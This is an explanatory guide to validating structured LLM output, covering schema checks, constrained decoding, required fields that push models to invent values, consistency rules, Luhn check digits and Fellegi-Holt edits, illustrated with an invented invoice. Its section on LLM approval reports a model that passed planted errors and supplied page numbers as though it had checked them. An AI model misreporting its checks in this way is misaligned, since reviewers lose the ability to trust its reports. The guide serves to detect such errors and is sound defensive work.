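# Output validation and uncertainty communication for reviewers of AI-generated results

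## What a reviewer of AI output has to judge

Output validation means testing what an AI system returns before anyone acts on it. Uncertainty communication means showing people how far they can rely on the result, and on which parts. Both matter when organisations use large language models (LLMs, programs that generate text in answer to a prompt) for routine work such as reading invoices, extracting figures from research papers or deciding where a complaint should go. Software can test part of the result. A reviewer, the person who accepts, corrects or rejects the result before it takes effect, has to judge the rest, usually with the help of a stated reason, a citation or a confidence score.

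Errors that look like complete answers are awkward for a reviewer because, unlike a blank field, they don't prompt anyone to check. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on real business invoices and found about 26% of the fields wrong. According to the paper, a model asked for the value of a named field tends to supply one even when the document doesn't contain it. GPT-4o is now an old model and a newer one would presumably do better, but this tendency does not obviously depend on the model's age.

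### From the source documents to the action

The model receives source documents and instructions, and returns an output record, which is the structured result for one case, made of named fields and their values. Software then tests the record, usually starting with whether it matches its schema, a machine-readable description of the required fields, their types and their allowed values. Records that pass go to a reviewer, whose decision is followed by an action, such as making a payment or assigning a complaint to someone. Some designs shorten this process, such as Kumar's proposed workflow, in which a person reviews only the fields without high confidence scores.

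An error can enter at any point, including in the material an agent starts from. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing an AI agent's mistakes back to its source material, describes an agent that checked a $45,000 invoice. The agent correctly found that the vendor had approved status and that the purchase order matched the invoice amount, but the written procedure it followed was out of date. Current policy required the procurement department to review every invoice above $25,000. The vendor's database entry carried a flag saying so, but the old procedure didn't instruct the agent to read it. Anyone checking the agent's work against that procedure would have found nothing wrong.

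For this reason, it also helps to log each stage separately. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, a benchmark of business tasks, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) recommend recording three events: what the model's provider returned, what the local schema accepted, and what the scorer or reviewer decided. Otherwise, a reviewer can mistake acceptance at one stage for approval at the next. They summarize this as "Parseable is not postable", meaning that output that can be parsed is not necessarily fit to enter in an accounting ledger.

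### An invented invoice

The following case is an invention, companies and all. A supplier sends an invoice dated 3 March 2026 for three units at €480 each and delivery at €400, total €1,840, payable in 30 days. The contract between the two firms has a payment term of 45 days. The buyer's purchase order was for two units. An LLM with access to all three documents returns this record:

| Field | Value returned |
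|---|---|
| Total (€) | 1,480 |
| Due date | 2 April 2026 |
| Action | approve_payment |
| Reason code | MATCHES_ORDER |
| Citation | Invoice, page 1 |
| Confidence | 0.95 |

A reason code is an entry from a fixed list, attached to a decision to explain why the system made it. Given these documents, a careful clerk would enter €1,840 as the total, because the supplier is asking for that amount, and would hold the payment until someone had resolved the question about the third unit. Two units at the same price with the same delivery charge would come to €1,360, so the order supports neither the invoice's figure nor the model's.

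### Validity and correctness

The record is structurally valid because it parses, meaning that software can read it into its fields, and it satisfies its schema. The total is a number, the due date exists in the calendar, and the action and reason code both come from their lists. But the record is not correct, which would require its values and decisions to agree with the source and with the rules of the task. The UK Government Data Quality Hub's *Meet the data quality dimensions* (2021) gives the example of a database of eye colours, in which "pale" is an invalid entry, while "blue" is valid but still incorrect for somebody with brown eyes.

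A schema check can also reject a correct value. Suppose the model had read the invoice correctly but written "EUR 1.840,00" in a field that accepts only plain numbers. The check would reject the record, though a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the amount. Someone will notice that rejection, whereas a valid record with a wrong value gets further through the process. Such records are not rare, which is why *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores values separately from schema conformance. In tests by Shapiro and colleagues, an automatic scorer flagged 642 of 1,194 schema-valid extraction results. The tests used synthetic documents and the small model GPT-4o-mini, and no human confirmed the flags.

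Stricter schemas cannot close this gap because they still check only the record. *Data Validation* (van der Loo and de Jonge, 2020) defines a validation function as one that takes any data set that could have turned up and returns True or False, where both results must be possible. Let *d* be the record and *s* the documents behind it. A check on the record alone computes *v(d)*, but correctness depends on both the record and the documents, so it is written *c(d, s)*. Suppose another supplier's invoice really does come to €1,480, falls due on 2 April and matches its order. The model could return the identical record for it. Then *v(d)* must be the same for both invoices, although *c(d, s)* is True for this one and False for the original. To tell them apart, a check needs at least part of *s*.

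The rules of the task may be harder to obtain than the source. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which LLMs build AI agents, one task is to flag the supplier invoices that a human should stop and examine. The builder never receives the decision rule and has to learn it by questioning the customer. That seems realistic, because only one person in accounts may know, for example, how large an overcharge the firm will tolerate.

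### What a source states and what the model adds

Correctness is also harder to judge when sources disagree, as they do here, or are mistaken. It therefore helps to attribute each statement to its source. "The invoice charges for three units" is true even if the supplier shipped two.

A generated inference is a statement that the model produced by calculating, interpreting, choosing or guessing beyond what a source states. The due date is an inference because the model calculated it by adding the invoice's payment term to the invoice date, although the contract has a different term. The decision to approve is also an inference. No source contains the total of 1,480, although it looks like a source fact.

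Provenance is the record of where a statement came from and what happened to it on the way. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), an introduction to the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standards, describes it as information about the things, activities and people that produced a piece of data, which can be used to assess the data's quality or reliability. A statement with excellent provenance can still be wrong. The record for 2 April could be complete (invoice, page 1, 3 March, plus 30 days) and every step could check out, but the date would be wrong if the contract governs. An answer of "17 April 2026" with no source might be right, but it would give the reviewer nothing to verify it by.

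### The faults in the record

The total has two digits in the wrong order. A schema check accepts 1,480 because it is a valid number. A consistency check, which tests whether fields agree with each other, can catch the error if the record also includes the line items. Searching the invoice for the figure can catch it too. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a proposal for layered checks on business documents, treats a value that appears nowhere in the source as the strongest possible sign of fabrication, and one that a judge reading only the answer cannot see. But the search would miss the error if the model had returned the unit price, 480, as the total, because that figure does appear on the invoice.

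The reason code is false because the order was for two units. A reviewer can find the error by comparing the code with the purchase order, but not by checking it against the list of allowed codes, which confirms only that MATCHES_ORDER exists. Even a true code may not justify payment, as in the *TRACE* case, where the order did match the invoice amount but the match was not sufficient ground for paying. A true code may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't state what actually determined the model's output. A permitted-action list, which sets out the actions a system may take and any limits on them, applies to approve_payment itself. It would presumably allow the action here, perhaps up to some amount, since this system is meant to approve payments.

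The due date is calculated correctly, but it depends on a choice between two conflicting payment terms that the record doesn't reveal to the reviewer. Counting from 3 March, a 30-day term gives 2 April and the contract's 45-day term gives 17 April. If both firms are in the EU, the contract's term appears to take precedence. Under *Directive 2011/7/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), on late payment, a supplier can claim interest once the contract's payment period has ended, and the 30-day default applies only if the contract sets no period. The 17 April date also assumes that the invoice arrived on the day it was dated. The European Commission's *Late Payment Directive 2011/7/EU FAQs* count the days from delivery, which may have been later. Checking the contract would reveal the conflict. Labelling the date as an inference and listing both terms beside it would show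 the reviewer that a choice was made.

A citation supports a statement if the cited passage, read in context, establishes that statement. Here the citation leads to a real page that does show a 30-day term, but the page establishes only that the supplier wants to be paid in 30 days. Whether that term governs depends on the contract, which the record does not cite. A citation helps only a reviewer who opens the cited page, and here the reviewer would also have to open the contract.

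Finally, the confidence score is 0.95, with no indication of what it covers. The record makes at least four claims that could be wrong separately: the total, the date, the decision and the reason. If 0.95 applied to each claim and errors were independent, the chance that all four were correct would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If it applied to the whole record, the reviewer could not tell from it which claim to check first, though scores for each field would help. Whether the score can be trusted depends on its calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers, which only a test on many records can establish.

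### Errors that leave a trace

In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) give an invoice example with a score for each field, using a method developed at their company, Cleanlab. The record as a whole scores 0.18, the vendor 0.99, the currency 0.98, the date 0.03 and the total 0.16. The date and the total are both wrong. A reviewer can reject the date, 31 February 2024, without seeing the invoice, but has to compare the total, 1,530.50, with the invoice text to find that it should be $1,530.00.

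By that standard the invented record is a bad case, because its six fields are consistent with each other and show no sign of any of its errors. If the schema had also required the line items, a reviewer could have seen that they did not add up to the total. A designer can therefore expose some errors by asking for redundant fields, but this works only if the model does not get those fields wrong in a way that matches the original error.

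Other errors show up only by comparison, and some comparisons are more demanding than others. *Validation levels* (Morente-Oria, 2025), a page from the EU's statistical office Eurostat, ranks checks by how widely they reach, from the format of a file to agreement within one data set, then with other data from the same source, other sources, other domains within the organisation and finally other organisations. One example compares the exports that country A declares to country B with the imports that B declares from A. Checking the invoice against the purchase order is similar, because it compares the seller's account of the deal with the buyer's. None of the three documents can settle how many units arrived, so someone needs to see a delivery note or check the warehouse.

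### Why a pass mark is not enough

A pass means that particular tests found no errors. Morente-Oria (2025) writes in *Definitions* that a positive outcome does not guarantee correct data, while a negative outcome guarantees incorrect data. The second claim is too strong as a general rule, because he also distinguishes between hard and soft rules. Data that break a hard rule describe something logically impossible, such as a child older than their parents, but a break of a soft rule, such as a value suspiciously high by historical standards, is only a reason to check. A reviewer who sees a failed check needs to know which kind of rule produced it.

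Approval from another LLM calls for even more caution. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data from published sources and had an LLM check it. The LLM passed nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed every swap of rows or columns, 40 wrong cells in all, and gave page numbers for them as though it had found the entries there. Those page numbers are the most troubling result because they make it look as if the LLM checked the entries carefully. A newer model might catch more errors.

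Alongside the mark, the reviewer needs to know which tests ran, against which documents, and which claims no test checked. *AppSci-Bench* also scores more than the verdict, with 60% of the weight on flagging the right invoices, 20% on naming the right type of fault, and 20% on giving a reason with enough detail, such as amounts and line references, for someone in accounts payable to act on it. For the invented invoice, "ordered 2, invoiced 3" would help the reviewer more than a tick or cross.

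## Checking output against a schema

Software that receives a model's output usually reads it as JSON, a text format in which a record consists of named fields and their values. JSON Schema is a standard language for describing what a record must look like, and a program called a validator checks each record against that description. The check is nearly instant and always gives the same result for the same record.

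### A schema for the invoice record

The following schema fits the invented record, if the model writes the due date as 2026-04-02.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "total": {"type": "number"},
    "due_date": {"type": "string",
                 "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"},
    "action": {"enum": ["approve_payment", "hold_payment"]},
    "reason_code": {"enum": ["MATCHES_ORDER", "QUANTITY_DIFFERS",
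                             "PRICE_DIFFERS"]},
    "citation": {"type": "string"},
    "confidence": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1}
  },
  "required": ["total", "due_date", "action", "reason_code",
               "citation", "confidence"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword `type` sets the kind of value a field may hold. The total must be a number, so 1480 passes and "1480" fails, because JSON treats quoted digits as text. The keyword `enum`, short for enumeration, lists every value a field may take. The keyword `pattern` sets the format that text must follow. The date pattern here requires four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, so it accepts impossible dates such as 2026-02-31 and 9999-99-99.

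A validator enforces a schema's constraints, such as types and enumerations, but not the descriptions that schema authors often write beside them. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) includes a schema for IT support tickets whose severity field has a description suggesting "High, Medium, Low". The field's type is plain text, so a validator would accept "rather annoying". It would reject that value if the schema listed the three levels as an enumeration.

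The last two lines of the invoice schema apply to the whole set of fields. In JSON Schema, a field is optional unless `required` lists it, and unknown fields are allowed unless `additionalProperties` is false. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset about a metal-coating process, extracted from research articles with the help of an LLM, shows why both rules are useful. Some of the model's records were readable JSON but lacked fields or contained new ones. A missing field could mean that the article did not report the value or that the model had overlooked it. An unexpected field could hold the right information under the wrong name, and the project repaired some of these by matching similar spellings.

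### Checking afterwards or constraining the model

The simpler way to use a schema is to let the model finish and then run the validator. A record that fails can go back to the model for another attempt, or to a person.

Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model is still writing. An LLM produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before each choice. The decoder works out which tokens could legally come next, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule as

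*p*_constrained(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎) ∝ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎) · **1**[*x*ₜ is valid]

where *x*ₜ is the next token, *x*₍<ₜ₎ is everything written so far, and the last factor is 1 for a legal token and 0 for any other.

Suppose the model is about to generate the reason code, and for simplicity treat each code as one token. The model assigns UNCLEAR a probability of 0.5, MATCHES_ORDER 0.3, QUANTITY_DIFFERS 0.15 and PRICE_DIFFERS 0.05. UNCLEAR is not on the list of allowed codes, so the decoder removes it and doubles the other three probabilities. MATCHES_ORDER is now the most likely code, at 0.6. Without constrained decoding, a validator would have rejected UNCLEAR, and someone might then have looked at the invoice. Under constrained decoding, the record passes, and nothing in it shows that UNCLEAR was originally the most likely code.

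The decoder also blocks only tokens that would break the format immediately, regardless of what the allowed tokens lead to. Suppose the model starts to copy the total in the style common in continental Europe, as 1.840,00. In JSON, the full stop is a decimal point and the comma ends the field. The decoder therefore allows both, blocks the two zeros and leaves a total of 1.840, or one euro and 84 cents. Without the constraint, the output would not have parsed. Some methods weigh whole outputs instead of single tokens, but Lee and colleagues note that exact sampling of this kind is intractable, so in practice these methods approximate it.

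| Problem | Validator after generation | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field, extra field, wrong type, value not on the list | Rejects the record | Prevents it, if the decoder supports the rule |
| Refusal in prose | Rejects the record | Blocks the refusal, so the model fills in the fields |
| Output cut off at the length limit | Rejects the record | Can still happen |
| Schema feature the software does not support | Depends on the validator | The request may fail, or the rule may go unenforced |
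| Wrong value of the right form | Accepts the record | Accepts the record |

Refusals need careful handling because they can be the most accurate output available. In one test in *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 40 requests for JSON in prose, explaining why it could not fill in the fields from the material provided. The receiving software would register this as a crash. In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. That also breaks the requested schema, but a program can read it and pass the reason to a reviewer.

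Output from constrained decoding can still fail a schema check if it is truncated, because the decoder restricts which token comes next but can't ensure that the model reaches the end. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes a system that lets the model reason freely and constrains only the answer. If the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, the answer is empty.

Decoders also differ a good deal in how well they support the more advanced features of JSON Schema, as Tenckhoff and colleagues note from earlier work. Even when the provider enforced the schema, output from three commercial models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* matched it in only 95.6%, 86.9% and 80.8% of cases on meeting transcripts. The paper does not explain the failures, but the benchmark's limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may have cut some of those answers short. It seems sensible to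 run a validator even on constrained output, as Shapiro and colleagues did regardless of what the software library reported.

### Why the false reason code passes

The validator checks that MATCHES_ORDER is on the list of codes but does not read the purchase order, so it would accept the code whatever the order contained.

Constrained decoding does no better, because the schema allows all three codes at that point. The decoder rescales their probabilities by the same factor, so the most probable of the three stays the most probable. A longer list would not help either, since QUANTITY_DIFFERS is already on it and the model did not output it.

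### Required fields and invented values

A schema can also cause errors. Suppose the invoice had stated no payment term. The schema requires a due date in date format, so no valid record could show that the term was missing. The model could either break the schema or make up a date, and with constrained decoding it could only make up a date.

Usman tested this with questions that the input could not answer. In the main test, models had to describe how people were reacting to a social-media post, given the post and its number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply. Thirteen models answered the same question about the same posts in three formats: prose, a schema in which every field allowed null or "insufficient evidence", and a schema with required fields and no such option. The table gives the share of answers that described a reaction anyway.

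| Model | Prose | Option to abstain | Required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused in 39 of 53 trials) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused in all 40 trials) |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The clearest evidence that the format matters comes from GPT-5.5, which almost never invented a reaction when it could write prose. Most of the open-weight models also invented reactions in prose, so the format explains little of their behavior. These models were fairly small, with at most 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

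The option to abstain helped some models, but others did not use it. Usman repeated the test on five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding that always allowed "insufficient evidence" or null. On the three fields that described the reaction, none of the five chose either in any of their 40 trials. A direct instruction not to infer sentiment also made no difference to four of six models once the fields were required, although this part of the test had only ten trials per model.

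The type of field also affects whether a model invents a value. In a second test, GPT-5.5 received support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. It filled in the required sentiment field in all 20 trials, for example with "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. That field accepted only values from a closed list, so the model could not note that the information was missing. It never invented a customer quotation, because the quotation field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available". When the tickets included a transcript, the four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the invented values do not come from a general inability to do the task.

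*PhantomFill* has one author, and most of its figures come from 20 to 53 trials, so the exact percentages may not replicate. The results also vary by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an unseen crowd in 90% of trials but refused every time to describe the untranscribed customer. A firm that relies on an option to abstain would need to test it with its own model and fields.

Lists with a minimum length create similar pressure. *Padding to k* (2026) asked open-weight models to list the requests in an email, using a schema that required at least three or five items. When the email contained fewer requests, the models tended to pad the list, mostly with sentences from the email that were not requests. A reviewer who searched the email for those items would find them, and could wrongly accept them as requests. The invented invoice has two charges, one for the units and one for delivery. If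 its schema required three line items, a model might add the total as the third.

Sometimes a system's own instructions require the model to fill in a value it cannot find. Under the prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, a model that cannot find the value for a required field with a closed list of options must use the first option, unless the schema supplies a default. Applied to the invoice schema above, that rule would produce approve_payment and MATCHES_ORDER whenever the model found no evidence, and the reviewer could not tell this from a real comparison with the order.

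A small repair to the schema would let the due date be either a date or null and add CANNOT_DETERMINE to the reason codes. The fields should stay required, so that a null can be distinguished from a field the model omitted. Two 2026 benchmarks, both named *ExtractBench*, treat this distinction differently. The one on complex extraction separates a missing field from an explicit null, while the one on enterprise documents scores them identically. Both count a value as a hallucination if the correct entry was null, which is the error that matters most here, and the enterprise benchmark gives credit for a correct null.

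Neither change would have fixed the invented record. The purchase order was available, so CANNOT_DETERMINE would not have applied. The invoice and the contract each stated a payment term, so the due date was not missing, but a field that holds either one date or null cannot record two conflicting dates.

### How often valid records are wrong

*The Structured Output Benchmark*, published in April 2026, has the broadest coverage. It tested 21 models on 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, 209 about scanned or formatted documents and 115 about recorded meetings, each with a schema for the answer. The models received the documents and meetings as text, so the scores do not measure how well a model processes images or audio. The main measure, value accuracy, is the share of values that exactly match the reference answer. A record that fails the schema scores zero.

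The best value accuracy was 83.0% on the Wikipedia text, 67.2% on the image transcripts and 23.7% on the meeting transcripts, each from a different model. GPT-5.4's output matched the schema in 99.3% of cases overall, but its value accuracy was 79.8%. For one meeting record with a target market of "15 to 35 years", a model returned "25 to 35", which would not look odd to someone who had not read the transcript.

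These figures overstate how often the models made errors that matter. Exact matching marks "United States" as an error where the reference says "American", and it marks a correct list as wrong if the items are in a different order. A more lenient score, which gives credit for shared words, reached 88.7% for the best model on text. The tests also switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it, and models might do better with it on. The authors' company entered its own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall. That is a reason for some caution about the ranking, but it matters less for the gap between validity and accuracy, which appears for every model.

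Shapiro and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same business tasks and schemas through six Python implementations. Five were built on libraries for LLM applications, and one called the provider directly. The comparison produced 5,400 rows from 300 distinct task instances. Three of the libraries (PydanticAI, LangGraph and DSPy) returned valid records at least 99.8% of the time. The rate was 38.8% for Agno and the direct calls, and 32.8% for CrewAI.

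These results don't reliably rank the libraries. The direct calls scored exactly one third on three of the five tasks, and every task was run three times. This looks more like one working run and two broken ones than a model that usually gets the format wrong. In a pilot of 25 rows, the same implementation produced valid output every time, and the paper does not explain the difference. The comparison does show that a claim to "support structured output" is weak evidence of valid output until someone has counted the valid records received.

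Automatic scorers flagged 1,290 of the 3,691 valid rows, or about 35%. The rate was 61% for questions about company policy, 54% for extraction and just over 1% for summaries. A flag means only that the row scored below 0.99 out of 1, and people have not yet checked the flags, so the true error rate could be well below 35%.

### Whether enforcing the schema changes the answers

Tenckhoff and colleagues found that constrained decoding can affect the content of an answer as well as its form. They tested 22 open-weight models on 995 synthetic emails, comparing results when the schema was only in the prompt with results when software also enforced it. Enforcement cut outright failures from 1,597 to 18, and missing fields or values from 2,879 to 1,169. Wrong or superfluous values rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Some of that rise must come from outputs that had previously failed to parse and so had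 no values to count. But for one 14-billion-parameter model, the number of perfect records also fell, from 433 to 364.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, May 2026) reports a much steeper drop in accuracy for models small enough to run on a phone or a cheap graphics card. In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid both when the prompt simply asked for JSON and when the decoder enforced the schema, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 wrong entries with the schema enforced, 102 had the right date, time, attendee and topic but the wrong duration. One request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes, which the schema accepted because it only required the duration to be a whole number of at least 1.

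This result is hard to explain by masking alone. If all 200 unconstrained entries already satisfied the schema, a decoder that removed only invalid tokens should have had almost nothing to remove. Something else probably differed. Perhaps the prompt was worded differently, or the decoder accepted a narrower range of layouts than the schema allows. Ray does not identify the cause, but argues that the result should be attributed to the whole chain of model, decoder and serving software.

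Ray's larger experiment tested three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on arithmetic, logic and similar puzzles. Enforcement raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. One model, SmolLM2, gained accuracy because it often failed to produce usable JSON without enforcement. A 3-billion-parameter model, tested separately, lost 15.3 points of accuracy. All these models are very small by current standards, and Ray makes no claim about large ones.

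Tests on larger models give conflicting results, and size alone does not seem to determine how a required format affects accuracy. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constrained decoding reduced the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, from 92.5% to 35.0%, but raised a weaker model's from 0% to 75%. By contrast, enforcement changed the value accuracy of three commercial models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Lee and colleagues found that three recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when they had to answer in JSON, whereas all six open-weight models they tested, with up to 32 billion parameters, lost accuracy on average across formats and tasks.

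Findings also differ on where the loss arises. The open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested lost 3.9 points on average when merely asked for a format, and a further 1.6 from the masking. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse for three other models. Asking for the format changed accuracy by less than six points in either direction, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

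*Constrained Decoding* (2026) partly explains the conflict by arguing that many of the reported losses come from comparing different tasks. If the prompt asks for exactly the format that the decoder enforces, the decoder excludes only answers that would have counted as failures anyway, so it should not reduce accuracy. In the paper's experiments, constrained decoding did better than unconstrained decoding whenever the prompt and format matched, although reasoning inside JSON could still do worse than reasoning in free text.

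Even if that is right, reviewers also care whether errors are noticed. In the earlier example, the unconstrained model wrote 1.840,00 and the record failed to parse, while the constrained model wrote 1.840 and the record passed. A benchmark counts one error in each case, but only the first would alert anyone. Ray therefore recommends separately tracking the share of records that are valid but wrong.

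### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The usual remedy is to let the model work out the answer in free text and apply the schema only to the final record. For the invoice, the model might first write that the order was for two units but the invoice charges for three. The decoder would then constrain only the step that turns this mismatch into a reason code. If the model has to return the record immediately, it must choose a code without first writing out the comparison.

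*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) explains the benefit of delaying the format constraint in terms of probabilities. Let *q* be the question, *F* the format and *R* the model's reasoning. Ordinary constrained decoding draws the reasoning from *P*(*R* | *q*, *F*), which excludes any reasoning that breaks the format, even if it is sound. Delaying the constraint makes this distribution equal to *P*(*R* | *q*), so the format no longer affects the reasoning. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) keeps everything in one pass but uses a separate module to handle the format. The module estimates how likely each next token is to lead to a compliant result and adjusts the probabilities accordingly.

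The evidence for formatting in a separate step is fairly good. Lee and colleagues had models write either directly in LaTeX, a typesetting format, or in plain prose that they converted in a second step. The quality score of Qwen3-32B fell by 6.8 points with the direct method and by 0.5 with the two-step method. There were exceptions, such as SmolLM3-3B with its reasoning mode on, which did worse in two steps than in one. In Ray's small study of four models, 26.8% of results were correct with a schema that held only the answer, 36.5% with a schema that included a field for the rationale, and 40.7% when formatting came after the model had solved the task. Ray also reports 91.5% for late formatting in a calendar experiment, but that result only repackages the answers from the unconstrained run, so it adds no independent support.

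Reasoning in free text and then copying the answer into a record adds a step where mistakes can happen. A model could correctly reach €1,840 and then record it as 1,480. Keeping the free-text answer lets software or a reviewer compare the two. Long reasoning can also hit the length limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that Qwen3-8B scored an implausible 27.2% in an early run because the limit had cut off its reasoning.

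Having the model reason first does not solve the problem of required fields either. In Usman's tests, GPT-5.5 ran at a high reasoning setting and still filled in the sentiment field every time the schema left no alternative. Even if the model correctly concludes that an invoice states no payment term, the schema still has to allow a null due date.

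## Checking values against ranges, other fields and reference data

A schema checks the form of a value. Further rules can check whether the value is plausible and whether it agrees with the rest of the record or with data the firm already holds. A rule catches an error only if the error makes the record fail the check, and it raises a false alarm when a correct record fails.

A range check catches an error only if the value falls outside the range, however large the error is. Suppose the buyer's software accepts totals from €0 to €5,000. A total of €4,900 would pass, even though it is more than €3,000 too high for the invented invoice, and so would the model's 1,480. Adding a second rule can only reduce the number of values accepted, so it may catch more errors but may also reject more correct records.

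### Ranges and sums

Range checks work best on errors that change a value's order of magnitude or its sign. If the correct total were 1,840, a range check would reject 18,400 or −1,840, but swapped digits often stay within the limits. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, required a stroke-severity score to be a whole number from 0 to 42. If a patient's notes gave 21 and the model returned 12, the rule would accept the error.

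A narrower range catches more errors but can also reject correct values. If the supplier's earlier invoices all came to between €1,700 and €2,000, a rule based on that history would reject 1,480. It would also reject a correct total of €3,280 the first time the buyer ordered six units.

A consistency check can catch a wrong total that falls within the allowed range by calculating the total from other fields. Suppose the schema also requires the quantity, unit price and delivery charge, and the model returns 3, €480 and €400. The total should be 3 × 480 + 400 = €1,840, so the returned total of €1,480 fails, even though it is under the €5,000 limit. The check can still miss errors that cancel out. If the model had wrongly returned a quantity of 2 and a total of €1,360, the sum would have worked, and the quantity would also have matched the purchase order.

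The software's design can weaken the check. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, tested arithmetic rules on receipts. Their software allows a 0.5% difference for rounding, which would be about €9 on this invoice. It also calculates missing values from the others before applying the rules. A model that returned only the line items would therefore pass, because the software would calculate the total from those same items. The sum can test the model's output only if the model has read the total separately.

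Consistency checks can also catch sign errors. A synthetic bank statement in Lonkar's *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes a payroll payment of −480,000 rupees. Without the minus sign, the amount would still look plausible, but it would no longer match the running balance. Lonkar recommends reporting the result of each check separately, so that a coincidentally correct sum cannot hide a value unsupported by the document.

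### Check digits

Some identifiers contain their own consistency check. The last digit of a card number, for example, is a check digit that depends on all the others. Most card numbers use the Luhn algorithm, which works as follows for an invented supplier number, 40915:

1. Moving left from the check digit (5), double every second digit. The 1 becomes 2 and the 0 stays 0.
2. If a doubled digit exceeds 9, subtract 9. That is not necessary here.
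3. Add everything up, including the check digit: 4 + 0 + 9 + 2 + 5 = 20. The number passes because the sum is a multiple of 10.

The algorithm catches every error in a single digit and nearly every swap of neighbouring digits. If the model returned 40195, the sum would be 19 and the number would fail. The only swaps it misses are between 09 and 90. A 9 contributes 9 whether or not it is doubled, because 18 − 9 = 9, and a 0 always contributes 0, so 49015 also gives 20 and passes. The Verhoeff algorithm, published in 1969, catches all swaps of neighbouring digits but is more complicated.

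Check digits are good at catching swaps like the one in the invented total, but amounts of money don't have check digits. They are also worse at catching made-up numbers than miscopied ones. About one in ten random numbers passes the Luhn check, and another supplier's genuine number always does.

### Look-ups and comparison with the source

A catalogue look-up accepts a value only if it appears in a reference list, such as the buyer's list of suppliers. It would reject 49015 if no supplier had that number, but it would accept the wrong supplier's number. If the list is out of date, it will also reject a new supplier's genuine number.

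Look-ups are more useful when they fetch data to compare with the record. For example, the software could fetch the purchase order and require any record with the code MATCHES_ORDER to have the same quantity as the order. This rule would catch the false reason code. If the buyer's supplier file contained the 45-day payment term, a rule could also flag the due date of 2 April. Both rules depend on correct reference data.

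The software can also compare the record with the source document. Hemmer and colleagues required every extracted value to appear word for word in the text that optical character recognition (OCR) produced from the receipt. That check would reject 1,480. It would also reject the due date, which the model calculated, so it suits only values the model is supposed to copy. If the OCR software misreads a figure and the model reads it correctly from the image, the check rejects the correct value.

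An LLM can make the comparison without needing an exact match, but it is less dependable. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, the model missed most of the wrong dates planted in a table and accepted three of four random text excerpts that the researchers had inserted.

### Edit rules in official statistics

Statistical offices have long dealt with records that contradict themselves, because people make mistakes when filling in questionnaires. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* reports that most automatic methods in official statistics still follow the approach in *A Systematic Approach to Automatic Edit and Imputation* (Fellegi and Holt, 1976).

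Fellegi and Holt call a rule an edit. They show that any edit, however complicated, breaks down into statements that a certain combination of values is not allowed. In their notation, each statement has the form

*A*₁\* ∩ *A*₂\* ∩ … ∩ *A*\_N\* = *F*

where *A*ᵢ\* is a set of values for field *i*, and a record fails if all its values fall within these sets. An edit therefore describes what lies outside the accepted set.

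Their main example uses a household survey with two edits. Nobody under 15 can have been married (Edit I), and the spouse of the head of the household must be married now (Edit II). Together these imply that nobody under 15 can be the head's spouse (Edit III).

Suppose a record describes a married 12-year-old who is the head's spouse. It fails Edit I, which could be fixed by changing either the age or the marital status, but changing the marital status to single would make the record fail Edit II. The record also fails the implied edit, which helps identify the field to change. Age is the only field that appears in both failed edits, so changing the age alone is enough.

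Fellegi and Holt prove that once the list includes the implied edits, any set of fields that includes at least one field from each failed edit can take new values that make the record pass. They choose the smallest such set because it keeps as much of the original data as possible and, if errors are rare, probably contains the fields that are wrong.

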